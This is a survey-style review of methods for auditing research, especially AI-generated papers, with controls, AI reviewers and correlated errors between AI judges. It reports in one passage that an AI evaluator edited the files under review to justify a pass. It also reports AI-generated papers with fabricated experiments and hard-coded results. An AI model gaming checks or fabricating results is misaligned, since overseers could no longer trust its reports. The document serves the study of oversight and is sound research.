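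*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later narrowed this conclusion by showing that the outcome depends on the images. Its tests used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop passed these tests, highlighting the correct object and giving visibly different maps for a random network. The original failures are still good evidence against trusting those maps on ordinary photographs, but they don't show that the method fails on every task.

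**Probes.** A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal state. Many researchers took high accuracy as evidence that the network represents grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that the probe might simply have learned the task itself. Their control gave every distinct word a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. They defined

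selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on the first layer of ELMo, a language model | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were equally accurate, but the second probe could also memorise almost everything, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The control also cast doubt on a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0).

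Critics accepted the need for controls but objected to this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one label in the control task. This makes the task unlike natural language and rewards pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its proposed method scored 74.5% on a control task. That score would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper questions whether success on a control task always comes from the probe. Selectivity is therefore useful as a warning but a poor basis for ranking different kinds of probe.

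Newer controls are more specific. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying a model's internal state from one point in its reasoning will recover the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The study therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success. All 50 probes in its main results did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

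**Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder describes a network's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, in the hope that each has a meaning people can understand. Automatic scoring has a language model describe what activates a feature, then tests how well a model can use that description to predict where the feature will be active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders trained on ordinary language models with autoencoders trained on copies with random weights. In many settings the two groups scored similarly, especially for larger models. Scores fell to about chance when the researchers replaced the text input with random noise, so the scoring method could at least detect a complete lack of structure.

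Features from random networks did differ from those of trained networks. They mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens (words or word fragments), and they didn't become more complex in later layers, as features from trained networks did. A feature that responds only to one word is easy to describe and predict, so it can score well. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepts the results but attributes them partly to the automatic scoring. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which the scores distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones. The control therefore shows that a high score is weak evidence of learned features, but it doesn't settle whether autoencoders find any.

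In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) added a positive control. They generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and tested whether four types of autoencoder could recover them. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Yet all four explained about 71% of the variation in the data, which would have looked like success if the true features had been unknown.

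They also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping important parts at or near their random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. Both groups had the same data and settings, so unequal tuning can't explain the similarity. However, one restricted version still allowed each feature to turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting direction, which leaves considerable room for learning.

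Repeating the training with a new random seed is a simpler test. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the autoencoder's seed and found that just 30% of the features in a large dictionary for Llama 3 8B appeared again. A paper that reports a feature from one seed should at least show that it appears with other seeds.

The best control depends on the claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained a simple probe on a completely random network, and the probe still predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. Beating chance is therefore too low a standard for a claim about what a network learned in training. Such a claim should be tested against a random network or, if it is about particular layers, against a network where only those layers are random.

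### Automated checks for errors of method

Programs can look for some of these errors without a person designing each control, but they need positive controls of their own. In *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026), researchers planted violations in a railway signalling dataset and applied 42 rules. Seven rules found violations, all of them planted, and 28 passed. The other seven had nothing to check, for instance because the track had no loops, and the program reported them separately. Counting them as passes would have given false reassurance.

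*scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a linter, a program that checks research code for known mistakes without running it. Large language models wrote a question in advance for each of the 66 patterns it covers, such as whether the code scales its data using averages from the training and test sets together. A small model on a single graphics card then answers all the questions about a file in about one to two and a half minutes.

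| Test material | Who judged the flags | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 planted bugs in generated scripts | A language model | 85% | 58% |
| Public notebooks, leakage in preprocessing | People | 100% | 65% |
| Public notebooks, repeated use of test data | People | 18% | 80% |
| Public notebooks, overlapping training and test data | People | 0% | None found |
| Code from 38 papers, used to improve the linter | A language model | Not measured | 62% |
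| Code from new papers | A language model | Not measured | 54% |

The linter was 97.7% accurate on its own test files, which greatly overstated how well it would do on real code. It is least reliable on the most serious errors. In the 38 papers, only 5 of 21 flags for critical problems such as leakage were correct. A linter also can't detect duplicates that exist only in the data files. Samsonau acknowledges that older tools, which trace data through code using fixed rules, are more precise for the few types of leakage they cover. But 12 of the 17 new papers with suitable files had at least one confirmed problem, so a quick scan is a reasonable way to choose which lines to read first.

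An AI agent can go further by running the code and trying new tests. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, which does this for interpretability research. It checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, repeats the experiments, and tests whether the findings hold for new data or another model. In 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people, it found 67 of the 87 failures that human reviewers had found, plus 51 that they had missed. It usually took less than half an hour for an agent's project and about an hour for a person's, while human reviewers averaged 2.2 hours per project.

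In one project, a research agent claimed to have found the part of a network that handles unanswerable questions. The agent's control experiment contradicted this, because disabling that part had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling randomly chosen parts. MechEvalAgent pointed out the contradiction, while the human reviewers said only that the justification was insufficient. An auditor should therefore read the outcome of every control in the files, not just check that the agent ran one.

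The count of 51 extra failures should be treated with some caution. Bai and colleagues ran the evaluator three times and recorded a failure if any run reported one, which catches more real failures but also produces more false alarms. The human reviewers were co-authors of the study, and only one reviewed each project. In early tests, the evaluator sometimes edited the files under review to justify a pass, so the researchers restricted its access.

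### Rules and an AI auditor on faulty data

Dong compared fixed rules with an AI auditor on data tables, using measurements of concrete strength, aircraft wing noise, power plant output and superconductors. Each of the 280 tables had 120 rows and a description of its columns. Half were clean, and each of the others had one of seven planted faults. Dong wrote a rule-based validator from the column descriptions and froze it before making any of the tables, so it couldn't be adjusted to fit them. The AI auditor read each table four times.

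The validator flagged 92 of the 140 faulty tables and the auditor flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, so both flagged 45, the validator alone flagged 47, and the auditor alone flagged 20. The ranges below follow from these totals and from the faults the validator catches by design.

| Planted fault | Faulty tables | Validator flagged | AI auditor flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative values, −999 for missing data, or rounded values | 60 | 60 | 33–45 |
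| Duplicated rows | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Mixed units or swapped columns | 40 | 12 | 20–32 |
| Target values shuffled between rows | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The validator missed most mixed units and swapped columns because the altered values often stayed within the permitted range. The auditor could use its knowledge of the subject. In one table, it argued that three atoms whose radii differed by 135 picometres could not have an average radius of 1.6 picometres, a value the fault had converted to a different unit. But the auditor missed every duplicated row. Both checkers missed all 20 tables with shuffled targets and eight with mixed units or swapped columns.

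The validator flagged none of the 140 clean tables. The auditor flagged four, each with a request for fuller column descriptions. Another model flagged 67, and in at least 48 of those cases it misstated a basic fact about the file, such as the number of rows.

Language models can also write the rules. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) has a model write validation code from its knowledge of a dataset, and the code checks every row without further model calls. It achieved the best F1 score on each of five benchmark datasets, with scores ranging from 0.59 to 1.00. Rules about individual values still wouldn't catch a shuffled target, because every value is plausible on its own. An auditor could instead fit a simple model that predicts the target from the other columns and inspect the rows where its error is unusually large.

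## AI reviewers with and without access to code and logs

Rules and control experiments catch only errors that someone thought to test for. A language model can look for a much wider range of errors, but its success depends on its instructions and the files it can open.

Most AI systems that assess papers are reviewers, which comment on a manuscript's novelty, clarity and importance and score it as a conference referee would. An auditor has to name a specific error and show the evidence for it. A system can give a paper a sensible score without noticing that the abstract contradicts a table, so *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) measured reviewing and auditing separately. It compared language models' scores with those of human reviewers and counted how many of 145 planted errors the models detected. One planted error added "(p = 0.08)" to a statement that a method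 "significantly outperforms the baseline".

### Setting up an auditor

An audit should start from a list of claims. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) imagine an AI-generated economics paper that reports downloading US census data and analysing it with a two-way fixed effects regression, which compares changes over time in places with and without a policy. The imagined paper concludes that the policy had an effect of 15 percentage points, with p = .02. It makes at least four claims, and an auditor would need different files to check them.

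| Claim | Files to read | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| The data came from the Census Bureau | Download log, data files | A script generated the data |
| The method was two-way fixed effects | Analysis code | The code doesn't adjust for the year |
| The effect was 15 points | Output of the main run | The value belongs to a different run |
| The p-value was .02 | Output and list of all runs | The agent tried 30 analyses and reported the only significant one |

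A sound audit then has five more steps:

1. Give the auditor read-only access to the paper, code, data and logs, plus a separate copy in which it can run code.
2. Specify which checks it must carry out, such as opening every cited paper.
3. For each finding, require the sentence from the paper and the evidence against it, such as a line in a file or a command with its output.
4. Give each finding to a second auditor with instructions to refute it from the files.
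5. Label every claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable, so that readers can see what the audit left open.

Suppose the first auditor reports that the p-value should be .08 because that number appears in the log. The second auditor opens the log and finds that .08 came from a side analysis, while the main run gave .02. It rejects the finding, so the paper's author never has to deal with it.

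In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) used a partly mechanical version of this second pass to judge flags about numbers. One model call turned each flag into a calculation, another checked that the numbers appeared in the paper, and Python did the arithmetic.

Their study also shows why some checks should be compulsory. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested 12 AI reviewers. One, the coding agent Claude Code, had access to arXiv but never retrieved a cited paper. Another, their own system Skepthical, has to read the cited papers. On astrophysics, Skepthical found 47% of the planted citation errors, while Claude Code, given the same operating instructions, found 27%. On machine learning, Skepthical had no advantage (53% against Claude Code's 60%), possibly because the models already knew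 that literature well.

### What auditors find from the paper alone

SPOT is an early benchmark for finding errors in published papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, which introduced it, collected 83 papers with 91 errors that the original authors had acknowledged and that had led to a correction or retraction. Of the 91 errors, 37 were in equations or proofs and 27 were duplicated images. The models received each paper's text and images and had to list every error with its location.

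The best model in 2025, OpenAI's o3, had 21.1% recall and 6.1% precision. These figures imply that it found about 19 of the 91 errors and raised roughly 315 flags, almost four per paper. Its findings varied from run to run. A single run had an 18% chance of finding a given error, and four runs together had a 38% chance.

The precision figure may be too low, because SPOT counts a flag as false if it doesn't match a listed error. The list came from public complaints and retractions, which may not include every error in a paper. Based on experts' reviews of some flags, SPOT's developers considered it very unlikely that models were finding real errors missing from the list.

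Recall has since improved greatly. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) used 26 of the SPOT papers, containing 29 errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found over half of the errors in a single pass, and Google's tool found 26 (89.7%). This subset excludes duplicated images, so the results aren't directly comparable with o3's. The grading checked only whether a report contained the known error, so a report could pass with any number of false flags.

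### Sweeps of published papers

Researchers now run such checkers on large numbers of published papers. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (August 2026) reported that agents were proving good at finding faults in decades-old papers and reference databases.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an earlier sweep of AI papers with a checker based on GPT-5. According to 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, the checker looked only for objective errors and flagged at least one in 99.2% of papers, with an average of 4.7 per paper. More than half concerned mathematics or formulas. Many were probably minor, since only 31% of papers from NeurIPS and 24% from ICLR, both leading machine learning conferences, had an error that could affect how readers interpret the results. The NeurIPS average rose from 3.8 errors per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, but longer papers with more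 formulas could also explain the rise. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, note that the checker was fairly precise in manual checks but tended to miss errors.

A sweep of astrophysics was less successful. Its website announced an audit of 50,000 papers and 872 major errors found with Claude Opus 5.5. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that most of those papers got only a shallow screen for problems such as plagiarism and leftover chatbot text, and that the 872 errors came from detailed checks of 659 papers.

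Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, then examined a few of the flags. The first concerned a paper on how the chemical composition of galaxies changes over time. Torrey thought the paper's claim that simulations matched observations was perhaps generous, but supported by evidence and not an error. The AI's proposed correction relied too heavily on one way of calibrating the measurements, which researchers in the field generally avoid. Torrey chose papers he already knew, so his checks don't give an error rate for all 872 flags, but they show that nobody should have published the flags as errors without an expert check.

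Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to examine a few dozen mathematics papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five. One was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, where a proof described certain functions incorrectly. This result is encouraging, but a checker whose flags were right only half the time would still get five out of five about once in 32 attempts. The test also doesn't show how many mistakes the AI missed.

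### What AI reviewers missed at Agents4Science

AI-generated research can have errors in the text, and the code may not match what the text says. The Agents4Science conference published AI reviews of its submissions, and Chen and colleagues compared these with the fabrications that FabScore had found in 38 of the papers.

| Type of fabrication | Found by FabScore | Also questioned in an AI review |
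|---|---|---|
| Data differ from the description | 27 | 14 (52%) |
| Experiment differs from the description | 883 | 90 (10%) |
| Reported result differs from the actual one | 117 | 38 (32%) |
| Total | 1,027 | 142 (14%) |

The reviews missed most fabricated experiments because fabrication often leaves no trace in the paper. A table of hard-coded values, for example, can look normal. Of the 49 reviews that questioned at least one fabricated claim, 31 noticed a contradiction within the paper, and only two noticed a mismatch with the code.

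The 14% figure probably exaggerates how many separate problems the reviews missed. The 38 papers had an average of 27 fabricated claims each, and one hard-coded script can account for a whole table, so a reviewer who overlooks that script misses every claim in the table. The comparison also leaves out any fabrications that FabScore missed, so it can't show whether the reviewers caught any of them.

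### What changes when the auditor can read the code

SciCoQA tests whether language models can find differences between a paper and its code. Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected 92 real discrepancies from complaints on GitHub and from published attempts to reproduce papers, and added 543 artificial ones. In one real case, a paper described multiplying a layer's values by one learned number and adding another. The code first squeezed both numbers into the range 0 to 1, which the paper didn't mention.

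In one test, 22 models each received a paper and its code and were asked to list the discrepancies between them. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real discrepancies (46.7%). Without the paper, the leading models found about half as many. They could still find some because code folders often include a summary of the paper and a model may remember the paper from its training.

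The models were best at noticing when the code lacked a step described in the paper, and worst at noticing when the code contained an important step that the paper never mentioned. A model can look for each described step in the code, but to find an unmentioned one it has to decide which details matter, and code is full of details that no paper would include. Recall also fell as the paper and code got longer, and most of the leading models did worst on the newest papers.

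A benchmark like this can't measure precision directly, because a model may find real discrepancies that aren't on the list. Baumgärtner and Gurevych therefore checked three models' unlisted findings by hand for 20 papers. They added the confirmed findings to the original list, leaving out minor cases, for a total of 129 discrepancies.

| Model | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Recall |
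|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66 | 9 | 88% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53 | 3 | 95% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 72 | 31 | 70% | 56% |

Even these recall figures are probably too high, because the total includes only discrepancies that were on the original list or found by the three models. A flag from one of the better models is usually right, but a paper without flags may still differ from its code. None of the 22 models is among the strongest now available, and newer ones may do better.

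The models in SciCoQA could only read the code. Agents that also run it can check results, but the outcome then depends on whether the code works. In July 2026, a US company used an agent to audit all 168 papers selected for talks at ICML, another leading machine learning conference. 程 reports that 92 of the papers had at least five checkable claims. The agent reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of these 92 papers, and at least 80% in only 8.

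Many of the failures came from missing files or outdated software, and four papers depended on AI models that are no longer available. Other failures revealed contradictions. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but 6.31% were trained in the model released with it.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a larger experiment in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies and reviewed each other's work for 12 weeks. The agents were reliable checkers when they ran the code. Conditions were unusually favourable because every study came with code and data, and a shared ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from.

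### What the logs add

Code may not show how many experiments an agent ran before choosing one to report. Luo and colleagues tested how much an AI auditor gains from seeing both the code and the logs. They used projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist to build a set of 200 cases for each of four problems. Half the cases in each set had the problem.

The auditor, a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, received the task description, the paper and instructions for the problem it was checking for. For data leakage, it had to check that the test data was not used for training, choosing input variables or tuning. For selective reporting, it had to compare the reported results with the full history of experiments. It judged every case twice, once with the paper alone and once with the code and logs as well.

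| Problem | Accuracy, paper only → all files | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% → 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% → 80.0% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% → 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% → 70.0% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% → 74.0% | 47% → 78% | 44% → 30% |

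With the paper alone, the auditor did about as well as chance. With all the files, its overall F1 score rose from 0.48 to 0.75. Accuracy improved most for leakage, as one would expect for an error visible in the code. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require both code and logs for AI-generated papers.

A false-alarm rate of 30% is still too high for routine use. If one project in ten had a given problem, fewer than a quarter of the auditor's flags would be correct. Some of the errors may have been easier to find than natural ones, because the researchers planted them by hand and edited the logs to match. The auditor also received the code and logs together, so the test can't show how much each contributed.

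Newer models can make much better use of logs that are accurate and well organised, as Queen and colleagues found with DiscoveryAgent's traces.

### How the prompt and the question change the figures

Changing the instructions can matter as much as changing the model. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models and Claude Code either a one-sentence request for a referee report or a prompt of nearly a thousand lines that explained what to check. The table shows the share of planted errors each one found.

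| Reviewer | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, detailed prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 61% | 64% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 53% | 44% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 37% | 11% | 51% |
| Claude Code, with Opus 4.7 | 29% | 61% | 34% | 73% |

Claude Code had the same tools with both prompts. In the astrophysics test, it only read the paper and replied when given the short prompt, but it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts when given the detailed one. Tools alone therefore didn't help. More detail isn't always better either, since a concise version of the detailed prompt raised GPT-5.5's score to 69% on astrophysics but lowered it to 76% on machine learning. These scores were close to Skepthical's 71% and 77%.

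For most of these systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on unaltered papers were clearly wrong. This figure isn't comparable with the false-alarm rate in the test by Luo and colleagues because it is a share of flags, not of correct claims. It also leaves out flags the judges found ambiguous. Mathematics flags were much less reliable than others, with 30% judged wrong on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine learning papers. Skepthical's own mathematics module made those judgments, which may have favoured Skepthical in the comparison.

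A vague yes-or-no question can make a checker almost useless. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three models whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B did so for over 90% of the articles in six of the journals. In a few spot checks, some of the reported errors were not errors and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point. The question didn't define how serious an error had to be, and almost any long article contains a typo.

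Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested AI auditors on economics papers with planted errors. When each paper had one error, the best recall rose from around 30% in early 2025 to 99% in July 2026, with Codex 5.6 Sol. Recall was lower when a paper had several errors, as many AI-generated papers do. The auditors' confidence scores were also too unreliable to show which papers needed a human check. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision with an older model, so the 99% recall has no matching precision figure.

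### How human reviewers compare

People also miss most errors when they have little time, as Queen and colleagues showed in an hour-long test. The Russian science magazine N + 1 reports that language models are now better than people at finding flaws in the methods of clinical studies, and that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99% (Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*).

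Several experts can still notice more of a study's limitations than several models. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared experts' and models' assessments of research on microbes and cancer. The models' ratings of the strength of the evidence were usually within one level of the experts' consensus. But the models tended to name similar limitations, while the experts named different, complementary ones.

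Experts can also reject false flags, as they did with one in five of the flags Codex raised in Chen and colleagues' study. In the SPOT study, specialists in mathematics and materials science found that even the strongest models made mistakes typical of students. The models overlooked conventions of the field and couldn't follow some calculations unless the paper spelled out every step.

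## When the checker makes the same mistakes as the author

A second auditor helps only when it catches errors that the first one misses. If neither is good at spotting data leakage, running both will still miss most of it. An auditor can also make the same mistakes as the author. If a language model gets a formula wrong because it uses the wrong definition of a term, another model that uses the same wrong definition will accept the formula.

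Suppose two checkers each miss a share m of errors. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both always miss the same errors. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, the chance that both miss is the average of the product of the two counts. That equals the product of their averages, m², plus their covariance, which is ρ times the variance m(1 − m):

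chance that both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m).

The table shows the result when each checker misses 30% of errors.

| Correlation ρ | Errors both miss | Second checker's miss rate on errors the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 14.3% | 47.5% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 65% |
| 1 | 30% | 100% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the second checker brings only half the improvement that an independent one would.

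These figures assume that a flag from either checker is enough. This rule also increases false alarms. If each checker wrongly flags 10% of correct claims, two independent checkers together flag 19% of them. Requiring both to flag a claim cuts this to 1%, but raises the share of errors missed from 9% to 51%.

### Programs written separately that failed together

The classic evidence comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a majority vote decides the output. The method relies on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and each program had to pass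 200 tests before entering the experiment.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random tests. Six never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99% of the tests. The reported test statistic implies that, if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

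Programs from both universities shared failures, so a common teacher can't explain the result. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, but rounding can make the two comparisons differ in borderline cases. About half of the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing removes individual slips more easily than common misconceptions.

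Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had described it inaccurately. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI and supports the original finding. It gave the same specification to coding agents that used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. Among the 48 programs that passed the entry tests, two or more failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake was to use the circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them.

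Voting still helped. The average number of failed tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and the highest number fell from 10,469 to 419. Voting corrects a mistake made by only one of the three programs, but not one that two of them share.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar partial benefit with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and 24% when all five came from the same model.

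### How often language models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers, they would have matched 33% of the time.

A panel of correlated judges contains less information than its size suggests. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, then

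effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven model families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so together they were worth only 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

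Stronger models may share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors correlated at 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five much weaker models. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for company and architecture. They cite *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) for the same pattern.

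Stronger models don't always make more similar mistakes. On a second dataset, Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of three Gemini models were about as correlated as those of the weaker models (0.32 against 0.29). In the programming tests by Nogueira and colleagues, the stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, perhaps because there are many more ways to get a program wrong than a multiple-choice question. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume that upgrading two checkers will make their mistakes more independent.

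Independence also has to be weighed against accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added the five weak models to a panel of six strong ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. That was still below the 93.3% that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 achieved on their own.

Voting can even discard a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Quiz answers alone don't show which model is right, but an AI auditor can point to the line of code or log entry that proves an error. It therefore makes more sense to check the evidence for every auditor's flags than to take a vote.

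### Models that judge their own work

Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers to grade other models. The graders gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. Apparent favouritism towards a company's own models can therefore result from shared errors.

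Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured the effect on checking. They had 37 models solve problems and check solutions on nine benchmarks, and they defined

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct.

Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in another model family. If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Lu, Teehan and colleagues suggest that newer models gain little from checking themselves because they already check their work while solving the problem. Qwen3 models, for example, used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers.

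Models don't always overrate their own answers. On one benchmark in *UDA* (2025), their self-ratings ranged from 38% below other judges' ratings to 90% above them. A high self-rating can also be deserved. According to Dong's summary of *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), models mostly prefer their own answers because stronger models give better ones. The summary also says that this preference does harm when the answer is wrong, which is the case an auditor is supposed to catch.

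### Dong's tests on general and scientific code

Dong also tested CrossAudit's cross-company auditing on code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two short Python functions for each of 540 problems, with access to only some of the tests for each problem. The errors to find were in 110 functions that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. For comparison, Dong used 150 functions that passed both.

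The auditors saw the problem description, the visible tests and the code. A function counted as flagged if any reading reported a problem serious enough to block it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 10.7% of the faulty functions after one reading and 30.0% after eight. After eight readings, it had also flagged 16.0% of the correct functions.

If the eight readings had missed errors independently, together they would have found about 60% of them. Repeated reading removes some of a model's random variation but helps little with errors the model overlooks nearly every time. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found the same limit when models repeatedly estimated unknown quantities. In Dong's study, the eighth reading still added 1.9 points of recall, so eight readings had not reached the limit. Pooling 20 readings from three models raised recall to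 48.2%, with 36.0% false alarms.

Dong then replaced the auditor with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than Haiku from the same company. The result of the comparison depended entirely on which findings counted.

| Auditor, eight readings | Blocking findings only: recall | False-alarm rate | Any finding: recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.0% | 16.0% | 34.5% | 19.3% |
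| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 59.1% | 34.0% |

Sonnet missed almost everything under the rule Dong had fixed in advance. When minor findings also counted, it found far more than GPT-5.6 Terra did, but raised more false alarms. Much of the difference between the two models therefore comes from how they rated the seriousness of their findings.

The second study used steps from scientific programs, again written by Haiku, with 81 faulty and 150 correct examples. The auditors saw no tests. The instructions first presented the whole research problem as the task, although the code covered only one step. Dong then changed the stated task to writing that step's function and left the code unchanged.

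| Task in the instructions | GPT-5.6 Terra: recall | False-alarm rate | Claude Haiku 4.5: recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | 87.7% | 68.7% | 40.8% | 27.3% |
| One step | 72.8% | 36.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

GPT-5.6 Terra sometimes flagged correct code because one step didn't solve the whole problem. An auditor's instructions should therefore state exactly what the author was supposed to deliver.

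Haiku found far fewer errors in its own code than GPT-5.6 Terra found in the same code, which shared blind spots would explain. But Haiku may just be a weaker auditor, and it also flagged less of the correct code. The comparison with Sonnet has another problem because Sonnet ran at temperature 0, which makes a model's output nearly the same each time, so its eight readings had little chance to find anything new. They raised recall by only 3.0 points over the first reading, compared with 19.3 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

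Some errors may also have been impossible to recognise from the material the auditors had. GPT-5.6 Terra, Haiku and GPT-6 Astra all missed the same 57 of the 110 faulty functions. Two AI raters judged that for 44 of these, the problem description didn't specify what the hidden tests required. Auditors would all miss such errors even if they had nothing else in common.

To isolate shared blind spots, a study would need code written by models from at least two companies. A model from each company would audit all the code, with the same sampling and false-alarm rate. If Claude missed more of Claude's errors than GPT did, and GPT missed more of GPT's errors than Claude did, a difference in general ability couldn't explain both results.

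### Ways to make a check more independent

| Change | What it helps with | What the author and checker may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Model from another company | Habits of one model or family | Misconceptions from similar training text |
| Different information | Reliance on the author's account | False logs, an ambiguous task |
| Different method | Errors that a reader tends to overlook | Faults that neither method covers |
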